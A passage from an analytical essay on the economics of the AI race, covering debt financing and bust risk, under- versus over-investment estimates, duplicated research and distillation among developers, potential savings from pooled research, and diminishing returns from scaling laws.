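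Borrowing has become more important as the build-out has grown. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) predicted that companies would have to rely less on operating cash flow and more on debt, but described the risks to financial stability as moderate. Bonds were the hyperscalers' main source of outside financing, with more than $100 billion issued in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). By June, BIS's annual report warned that the terms of many private deals were so poorly disclosed that companies might be pledging the same asset to several lenders.

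The annual report compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each, a real technological advance attracted more capital than its commercial returns justified, and the reversal brought a recession. The comparison shows that investors can lose money even on a useful technology. It is weaker evidence about waste, because it covers only booms that ended badly and people kept using the railways after the shareholders lost their money. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles in new technology can bring real benefits if shareholders, not lenders, finance them. On this view, even large losses for investors need not worry policymakers unless AI depends on bank credit or encourages risk-taking elsewhere.

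### Who would benefit from a bust?

After the telecoms bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment cheaply and compete with the firms that had overbuilt. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) doubt that this would happen with AI, because chips have short useful lives. By the time an entrant had bought used chips and found customers, the chips might no longer be worth running. Buildings and power connections last much longer and would still have value after a bust, but an entrant would need to buy new chips to use them.

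Kshirsagar and Chen think the most likely outcome is that customers find it costly to move their software to another provider, so today's groups of allied companies would stay dominant even if better products appear. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the danger to the consolidation of the railroads, since the strongest firms could absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first. A bust could therefore end much of the duplicated research without any of the benefits of sharing it. The survivors would have fewer rivals to steal business from and less reason to cut prices.

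### Evidence that developers invest too little

Zhang, Zhang and Xu reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the BIS in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (December 2026). They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They combined the number of tokens each model served with its price and a measure of its capability built from 40 sets of benchmark results. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

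Their main finding is that the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, counting from the end of its first month on sale, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. Price changes account for almost none of the loss, since developers rarely change a model's price once it is on sale.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on new versions only replaces value that competition has destroyed. This is less wasteful for society than it sounds, because the lost value is the developer's. The old model works as well as it did before, and its customers left because they found something they preferred. Developers also keep much of what they learned. The methods and data they carry into their next models lose value at about 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than the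 models themselves.

To find out whether society gains or loses, Zhang and colleagues compare business stealing with the customer benefits that a developer doesn't capture. In their main calculation the ratio between the two depends only on market shares:

(1 − o − s) / (1 − s).

Here s is each leading developer's share, and o is the share of everything else, such as free versions and small models, which the calculation assumes earn no profit. At the start of 2026, there were three leading developers, s was 0.27 and o was 0.19. The ratio is therefore 0.54 / 0.73, or 0.74. When a developer improves its model slightly, its rivals lose 74 cents of profit for each dollar of benefit that customers get without paying for it. Society would value the improvement 17% more than the developer does, so the developer invests too little.

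Customers who switch from a free or very cheap model matter most in this calculation. They gain from the better model, and no rival loses profit when they leave. The share of free and very cheap models fell after May 2025, which raised the ratio from 0.64 to 0.79. Better open-weight models would lower the ratio. Their progress relative to the frontier during the period would, on its own, bring it down to 0.51.

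However, the formula gives a number below one whenever the free and cheap alternatives have any customers, so the market shares could never have shown that developers invest too much. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculate the ratio without assuming that developers set the most profitable prices. They multiply the rivals' combined share by the profit margin and by λ, a measure of how strongly customers respond to price. (This λ is unrelated to research speed.) For margins between 40% and 80%, the result lies between 0.15 and 0.89, depending on the estimate of λ. At an 80% margin, the ratio would exceed one only if λ were above 2.3, and the highest estimate is about 2.

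These results are more informative because they could have come out above one. But both inputs are uncertain. Prices change so rarely that it is hard to tell how customers respond to them. Nobody outside the companies knows the margins on closed models, so the range comes from comparing developers' prices for their open-weight models with the lowest price at which another company serves the same model.

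OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are mostly software developers, who can change models by editing one line of text. The data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and large companies' negotiated contracts. Where customers have fewer free or cheap alternatives, the ratio would be closer to one.

### What if rivals respond?

The ratio of 0.74 is calculated with the other developers' investment plans held fixed. If a better Claude prompts OpenAI to spend another $5 billion on its next model, the calculation leaves out both the cost and the benefit of that spending. This is a large omission in a study of a race, and Zhang and colleagues try to address it with a model of two competing developers.

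In each month of this model, a developer either releases a new version or keeps selling its old one. Zhang and colleagues work out how often the two developers would release versions as rivals, as a cartel that maximizes their joint profit, and under a planner who also counts customers' gains. The planner's release rate depends on λ, because the less customers respond to price, the more money an improvement must be worth to them.

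| | Release costs 0.6% of yearly market revenue | Release costs 4% of yearly market revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 3 releases a year each | 1.3 |
| Rivals | 4 | 1.5 |
| Planner, λ = 1.87 | 6 | 3 |
| Planner, λ = 0.69 | 12 | 4 |

The rivals release versions more often than the cartel but less often than the planner would. Between costs of 1% and 3%, the model has no stable outcome of the kind studied. Where it has one, business stealing speeds up releases, but not enough to offset the weaker incentive to release that comes from giving benefits away.

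But in this model the research frontier advances at a steady rate whatever the developers do. They decide only when to turn the latest research into a product. The model supports the view that rivals don't release too often, but it can't show whether they spend too much on the chips and experiments that advance the frontier, which is where most of the money goes.

In the calculation behind the 0.74, a developer's compute improves only its own model, so the planner has to improve each model separately and can't do the research once and give everyone the results. This restriction matters even more for shared research, because a pooled project might produce the same improvement for much less, even if Zhang and colleagues are right that society would want separate developers to invest more.

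### Why the two estimates disagree

In the BIS paper, Rungcharoenkitkul studies the capital that companies commit to the build-out, much of it in chips and data centres, while in the depreciation paper, Zhang and colleagues study spending that improves models. Companies could build too many data centres too early and still put too little of their capacity into research. Customers' gains are central to Zhang and colleagues' calculation, but the surplus in the BIS annual report omits them. Rungcharoenkitkul, however, allows each company's spending to affect what the others do.

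The papers also make different assumptions about how developers split the market. In the BIS model, a few companies earn most of the revenue, so a small advantage can be worth a great deal. In the depreciation paper, customers choose among models based on quality and price, and a developer that falls behind keeps some of its customers.

The OpenRouter data give mixed evidence for a winner-take-most market. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, but its share moved between one-third and two-thirds, and two other developers each kept more than 5% throughout the last year of that period. When a developer pulled ahead of the other leaders in capability, about 60% of its lead was gone a year later. A company in this market has to keep improving to stay ahead, and so far no lead has been permanent. The winner-take-most assumption therefore looks too strong for 2024 to 2026, though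 companies may be spending to gain a dominant position that they expect to emerge later.

The evidence doesn't establish that the AI race as a whole costs more than society gains. Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate is a serious warning for lenders and shareholders but weaker evidence of waste, because large gains for customers could outweigh the companies' losses. Zhang and colleagues' estimate suggests too little investment, but it leaves out the part of the race where overspending is most likely.

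### Why duplication doesn't prove waste

Even if five companies are paying for the same research, the duplication isn't enough to show that a race is inefficient. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) sets out conditions under which competition leaves all the competitors worse off. Two of them are enough to guarantee this: each competitor does better by racing, whatever the others do, and all of them would do better if they all held back. Dasdan argues that AI development is a failure of this kind when those conditions hold. Whether they hold depends on what the competitors gain and lose, which a count of repeated experiments doesn't measure.

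The contest for $100 billion satisfies both conditions if each firm can spend either $8 billion or $16 billion. Each firm does better by spending $16 billion, however many of the others do, but if all five spent $8 billion, each would make $12 billion instead of the $4 billion it makes when they all spend $16 billion. The conditions cover only the firms, so an agreement to stop racing could help every developer and still harm society. In the release model, for example, the cartel gains when both developers hold back, but its customers wait longer for better models.

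Some duplication is useful. Suppose five developers try to solve the same problem in different ways, each at a cost of $1 billion and with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The fifth attempt accounts for about 7 percentage points of that. If the solution is worth $20 billion to society, the fifth attempt is worth about $1.4 billion, more than it costs, even though most of the money may look wasted in hindsight.

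If all five instead try the same approach, they all succeed or fail together, and society has paid $5 billion for a 30% chance of success. Developers that keep their results secret can't easily tell whether they are trying the same thing. A pooled project could deliberately choose five different approaches, or stop the others as soon as one worked, but its managers might agree too quickly on a single approach and miss the one that would have succeeded.

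## How much of the rivals' research is duplicated?

Frontier developers don't publish lists of their experiments, so outsiders have to judge the overlap from indirect evidence. They can estimate how developers use their research compute, watch how quickly one company's discovery appears in another's products, and compare the finished models.

### What research compute pays for

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. It estimates 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

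The OpenAI estimate is based on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the research cost to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would account for about 8% of it.

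The most expensive final training run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumed that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The run would have cost about $130 million with every input at its low end and about $1.2 billion with every input at its high end, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated what the final runs had cost, using the formula

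cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, costs about $6.7 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu considered utilisation of 15% to 35% plausible for most training, and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost anything from $3.6 million to $17 million.

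MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, so MiniMax may not differ from the other two companies. The conclusion that final runs take a minority of the money is much better supported than any ranking of the three.

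Two projects with open records show the same pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the chip time used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training logs of Moshi, a model for spoken conversation from the French laboratory Kyutai.

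| Developer or project | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours, excluding synthetic data | 17.8% |
| Moshi | About 3 million chip-hours | Under 4% |

The first three rows measure money and the last two measure chip time, neither of which is the same as the number of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The OpenAI figure is also old. The company's compute spending has grown roughly sevenfold since 2024, when it was about $7 billion, and the share going to final runs may have changed.

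Moshi's share is so low partly because much of the project was new. The final run took 15.5% of the compute for its standard language model, but 3.9% for the first training stage of the speech model. Kyutai, a new laboratory, spent about 44 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip running for a year) developing the language model, not counting the final run. Other companies had already built many such models, so better access to their experience could have saved some of that work.

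At the three companies, 77% to 90% of research spending goes to work other than final training runs, and much of that work could be duplicated. The spending figures don't show how much is, because an experiment costs the same whether it is the first of its kind or the fifth.

### How discoveries reach rivals

Rivals learn from each other's publications and hire each other's staff. They can also learn a lot from a product release, even if the company explains little about how the product works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether learning in these ways lets companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up.

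After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals had their own within months. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Knowing that a method works can help a company, because it can then concentrate its effort on that method.

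The case of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better documented. A small academic team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute. DeepMind published the missing details the same day RoseTTAFold's paper appeared. If it had published them seven months earlier, the academics could have started from its methods instead of working out their own.

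Distillation is another route. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models made by Alibaba. The table shows the smaller models' scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
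|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores about a third lower on GPQA, so the saving depends heavily on which abilities the company wants to copy.

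American developers say Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, even 10 million exchanges would yield 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. OpenAI has made a similar allegation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

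In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory, which names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say it has greatly shortened the companies' development and reduced their training costs. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out, the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. They also don't show how much research distillation replaced.

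### Why copying doesn't remove the need for research

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A company that learns a rival's method on the day of release may still need three months for a training run, while the rival keeps improving. Leaders also gain ideas and staff from elsewhere, because they read academic papers, study open models and can pay researchers more. Distillation helps the followers most, and Epoch AI's weak guess is that it narrows the gap several-fold. However, a much smaller model can't gain all the abilities of the model it is trained to imitate. Followers probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and leaders can withhold their best models.

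MiniMax and Z.ai also use far more research compute for other work than for final runs. If they could copy what works, they should need fewer experiments than OpenAI and so use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax does use a larger share, but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Some of those experiments probably rediscovered things that the leaders already knew. But the two companies' research compute cost only $357 million together, about 7% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Even if all of it had repeated OpenAI's work, pooling would have saved little by frontier standards. The large potential savings are among the five frontier developers, whose methods are harder to study from outside.

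Repeating a discovery also costs less when companies can copy it. Suppose the first of five companies spends $1 billion on a discovery, and each of the others spends $250 million to reproduce it. They spend $2 billion in total, and sharing the discovery would save half of that. If each had spent the full $1 billion, the total would be $5 billion, and sharing would save 80% of it. Counting the companies that have reasoning models, as if each had paid the full cost, therefore exaggerates the duplicated spending.

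Developers probably learn less from their rivals' failures than from their successes. A released product shows that something works, but abandoned experiments usually aren't made public, so it would be hard to tell from developers' products whether they had repeated each other's failures.

### How alike are rival models?

Similarities between models might suggest repeated research. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

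Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two good models may also give the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. That suggests a common origin more than parallel research, but Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between the two models.

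Models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair of models. These percentages come from comparing numerical representations of meaning, so 80% similarity doesn't mean that two answers share 80% of their words.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. The median similarity was 70% to 72%, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 80%, the original paper's main threshold for convergence. The pairs in the original paper passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this baseline similarity. Its size is uncertain without a matching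 set of human answers.

Even if rival models really are converging, the cause could be something other than repeated research. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web data, similar training objectives and similar fine-tuning. Two companies could run entirely different experiments but train on the same web pages, and end up with models that make the same mistakes. They could also run many of the same experiments and release very different models because one company had better training data.

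In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for differences in know-how more directly. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from compute, release date and developer.

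The developer accounted for 14% to 18%. By this estimate, Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek about twice as efficiently. The estimates cover non-reasoning models on one test, and they could partly reflect better data or training aimed at that test. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

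Progress common to all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of the period. Mertens and colleagues call this shared progress, but developers may have made the same discoveries separately. The release-date effect rises by the same amount whether one developer publishes a method and nine adopt it or all ten discover it independently at about the same time, although independent discovery uses far more resources. The results do suggest that developers have some knowledge their rivals lack, which a pooled project could spread.

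### What would pooling save?

The duplicated share, d, is the fraction of a developer's research that its rivals also carry out for themselves. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on research, and half of each one's work is the same as the others'. They spend $50 billion in total, including $25 billion on five copies of the same $5 billion of research. A pooled project would pay for that part once and save $20 billion, or 40%. With N equal developers, the saving as a share of their total research spending is

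d(1 − 1/N).

If d is 0.2, five developers would save 16%, and even an unlimited number could save no more than 20%.

The formula assumes that all N companies run every repeated experiment. If only two of the five run each one, pooling halves the repeated spending, and the saving is 25% when d is 0.5 and 10% when d is 0.2. The formula also leaves out the cost of running a pooled project and any effect of pooling on the speed of research.

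The savings also depend on what developers pool. If they share their findings but keep training their own models, they still pay for separate final runs. Where those runs take 10% to 20% of research spending, sharing findings can save at most the other 80% to 90%, even if every experiment is a repeat. A single project that trained one model for everyone would also save on final runs, but customers could no longer choose between models.

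Savings of 16% to 40% would be large relative to research compute but modest relative to all AI compute. If the five frontier developers were using about 3 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, they would free roughly 0.5 to 1.2 million, or 3% to 8% of the compute then running worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that research compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. A company with that share would save 7% to 17% of its total costs, before counting any savings on staff.

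### Has anyone measured the duplicated share?

Nobody has published a measurement of d for AI companies, so 0.2 and 0.5 are only illustrations. The nearest evidence comes from *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at 228 tasks, many of them technical. The agents spent about 14% of all tokens reproducing solutions other agents had already found, and another 45% on attempts that produced no measurable improvement, some of which may have repeated earlier failed attempts. But researchers had given the agents the same tasks, while companies choose their own, so these figures can't be used to estimate d.

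Sharing finished work doesn't remove all the repetition. *AgentRxiv* (2025) tested three groups of AI agents that worked in parallel and shared their papers through a common archive. They wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task, while one group working alone wrote 40 and reached 78.2%. The three groups reached high accuracy sooner but cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single group. Some of the extra work was duplicated because the groups couldn't see each other's unfinished experiments. Some may have added little because there was little left to improve.

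*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2009 estimate by Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted, partly because researchers don't take account of earlier evidence, including unpublished failures. The estimate is for medical research and includes other problems such as poor study design, so using it as d for AI companies would be a mistake.

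An independent auditor could, in principle, measure duplication directly by comparing two companies' logs of their training runs, without showing either company the other's. Kyutai kept records of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, and the frontier developers presumably have similar logs. The auditor would have to weight experiments by cost, since 13% of Moshi's runs used 89% of the compute. Two companies might have most of their small tests in common and still spend most of their money on different experiments. Comparing only the largest runs would make the audit easier and still cover most of the spending.

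### Which repetition is worth keeping?

An auditor would also need to decide what counts as the same experiment. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that rediscovering innovations in parallel lowers the return on research, but also predicts that competing solutions will differ in their technical details. Two companies training models to use a web browser may choose different data and rewards, and one may succeed where the other fails. If the auditor labelled both projects "browser training" and counted them as duplicates, d would include independent attempts that were worth paying for.

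Repeating an experiment exactly can also be worthwhile to check its result. Suppose a $2 million experiment suggests a new training method, but there is a 10% chance that the result is a fluke and a $400 million final run based on it would be wasted. Repeating the experiment costs $2 million and, if it reliably detects a fluke, avoids an expected loss of $40 million. A third repetition would be worth much less, and a fifth company repeating it in secret would add almost nothing.

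A pooled project would therefore keep some repetition. If it ran each common experiment m times instead of once, the saving would be d(1 − m/N). For five developers:

| Duplicated share | Each common experiment run once | Run twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 48% |

Most small tests don't need to be run twice, but a result that decides how to spend billions may need more than two runs. The saving also depends on whether the project's managers can tell a useless repeat from an independent attempt before they know which one will work.

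## How much does a larger model add?

The race could waste compute even if no two developers ran the same experiment, because its larger models might be barely better than smaller ones. A "larger" model can mean one with more parameters or one that took more compute to train. Parameter counts and training compute rose together for years, and much of the disagreement about scaling comes from treating them as the same.

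### How prediction error falls with compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50% and 2.3 if p was 10%. The average loss over a large body of text measures the model's error.

In OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), this loss fell smoothly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

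The 2020 formula treats the whole loss as reducible, as if enough compute could bring it to zero. But nobody can predict human text perfectly, so later formulas add a floor:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α).

C is the number of operations used in training, L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid, and the rest is the reducible error. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which also changed how developers spend compute. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 1.9 times the data and put the rest into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same compute.

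Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version with L₀ = 1.7, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155. It gives the following results:

| Training operations | Reducible error | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.59 | 2.29 | 10.1% |
| 10²³ | 0.29 | 1.99 | 13.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 1.84 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.07 | 1.77 | 17.0% |
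| No limit | 0 | 1.70 | 18.3% |

Every row except the last takes a hundred times the compute of the row before it and raises the probability by less. With this exponent, though, halving the reducible error takes about 87 times the compute, not a million times. The same measurements can look like error falling very slowly towards zero or falling faster towards a floor, so the exponent means little without the rest of the formula.

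Both papers predate ChatGPT and reasoning models, and later work gives reasons for some caution about their formulas. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), even the power-law form may be partly an artefact of how researchers fit the curves. The general pattern of shrinking gains is much better established than any particular exponent.

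### Is scaling impressive or inefficient?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the usual graphs of scaling laws make poor returns look better than they are. Both axes are logarithmic, so a line that seems to fall steadily covers a huge range of compute but only a small range of loss. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the 2020 results imply that compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that fast.

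Ord finds the same pattern in finished products. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. People noticed a clear improvement each time, but in most fields they would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources. OpenAI's graph for o1 shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising roughly linearly as compute, both in training and in answering, rises exponentially. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, but in Ord's view they don't change how steeply the compute needed rises from one level to the next.

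The arithmetic is right, but how large the gain looks depends on the scale. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability given to the right token from 0.25% to 5%, a 20-fold gain. In the formula with a floor, 70 times the compute removes nearly half of the reducible error, so each GPT generation looks like a substantial step, although neither probability nor reducible error measures what users care about.

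Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. Developers had a lot of room to increase spending, and the benefits could be large enough to justify very high costs. If revenue rises fast enough with quality, each extra dollar of compute could even earn more than the last. Ord suggests this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

### Will cheap models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that diminishing returns will make the leaders' advantage fade. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Both start at $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Hardware gives each dollar 1.4 times as many operations every year, and better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers get these improvements, but the frontier developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. After t years,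 the gap in loss between them is

A × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t × C₀]^(−α),

where C₀ is the compute they start with. The values for the first 15 years are:

| Year | Frontier budget | Reducible error, $1,000 model | Reducible error, frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
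| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the frontier developer's budget keeps growing. If the exponent is close to the one in the 2020 paper, the gap peaks after about ten years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the meek developer gets better methods for free. If it got only the cheaper hardware, the gap after ten years would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09. A cheap model can be nearly as good as an expensive one partly because other companies paid for the research behind those methods.

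The ratio between the two errors keeps growing while the gap shrinks. In year 10, the meek model's reducible error is seven times the frontier model's. The two models may seem almost the same to users who care about the average quality of a paragraph, but the sevenfold difference could matter a lot in a long calculation or a large program.

Gundlach and colleagues also find that people who only want to run a model catch up sooner. The cost of running a model of a given quality was falling at least ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon pays for a much larger model, and eventually for the best one available.

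Gundlach and colleagues' data on actual models are mixed. They compared the best score on MMLU-Pro with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap shrank quickly, as their account of running costs predicts. But scores can't exceed 100%, so weaker models will catch up as the strongest near that limit. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they call these data inconclusive.

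Open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, and that lag hasn't been shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their model holds where developers use reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Their argument assumes that all AI models learn to imitate the same body of human text and so approach the same limit, but a model that learns by trial and error doesn't have that limit.

### Small models that beat large ones

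The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a more practical case against size in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, pointing to small models that outperform much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) beats Falcon 180B, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B, from an international group of researchers. Hooker sees these cases as part of a systematic trend and credits much recent progress to techniques that need little training compute, such as training models to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

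The cases look different when one compares compute instead of parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 38 × 10²³ |
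| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10²³ |

Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute. BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about half as much compute, because it was trained on very little text.

Developers have a commercial reason to make this trade. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that a company expecting many users can save money by training a smaller model on more data than would minimize the training cost, because each answer then costs less to produce. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B with far more compute than Llama 2 70B but kept the model the same size. Distillation can shrink a model further, but only after someone has trained a stronger one.

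After this correction, Llama-3 8B still beat a model with five times its training compute, so methods or data must have improved. But this doesn't show that compute adds little, which would have to be tested by holding the methods fixed and changing the scale. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 come close to such a test, because they all learned from the same examples. Better methods helped at every size, and the larger distilled models still did better than the smaller ones.

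A second point in Hooker's essay holds up under this check. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting how a model will do at a particular task, where progress is often irregular. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run may know roughly what loss to expect but not what the model will be able to do. This makes large runs riskier, though the model may turn out either better or worse than expected.

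### Why a small fall in loss can matter

People who build these models already know about shrinking returns. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that returns to scaling have always diminished. New models would be disappointing only if they did worse than the known power laws predict.

Average loss also gives little weight to rare but valuable abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic. If the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rose from 10% to nearly 100% on those tokens, the model's average loss would fall by only 0.0002.

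Small differences in accuracy also compound over a long task. If any mistake ruins a 50-step task and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 8% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the frontier developer's advantage also lasts longer when a test requires several correct answers in a row.

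Developers have also found ways to use compute that the early scaling laws didn't cover, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer. Both can improve results without adding parameters.

### How long a task can models complete?

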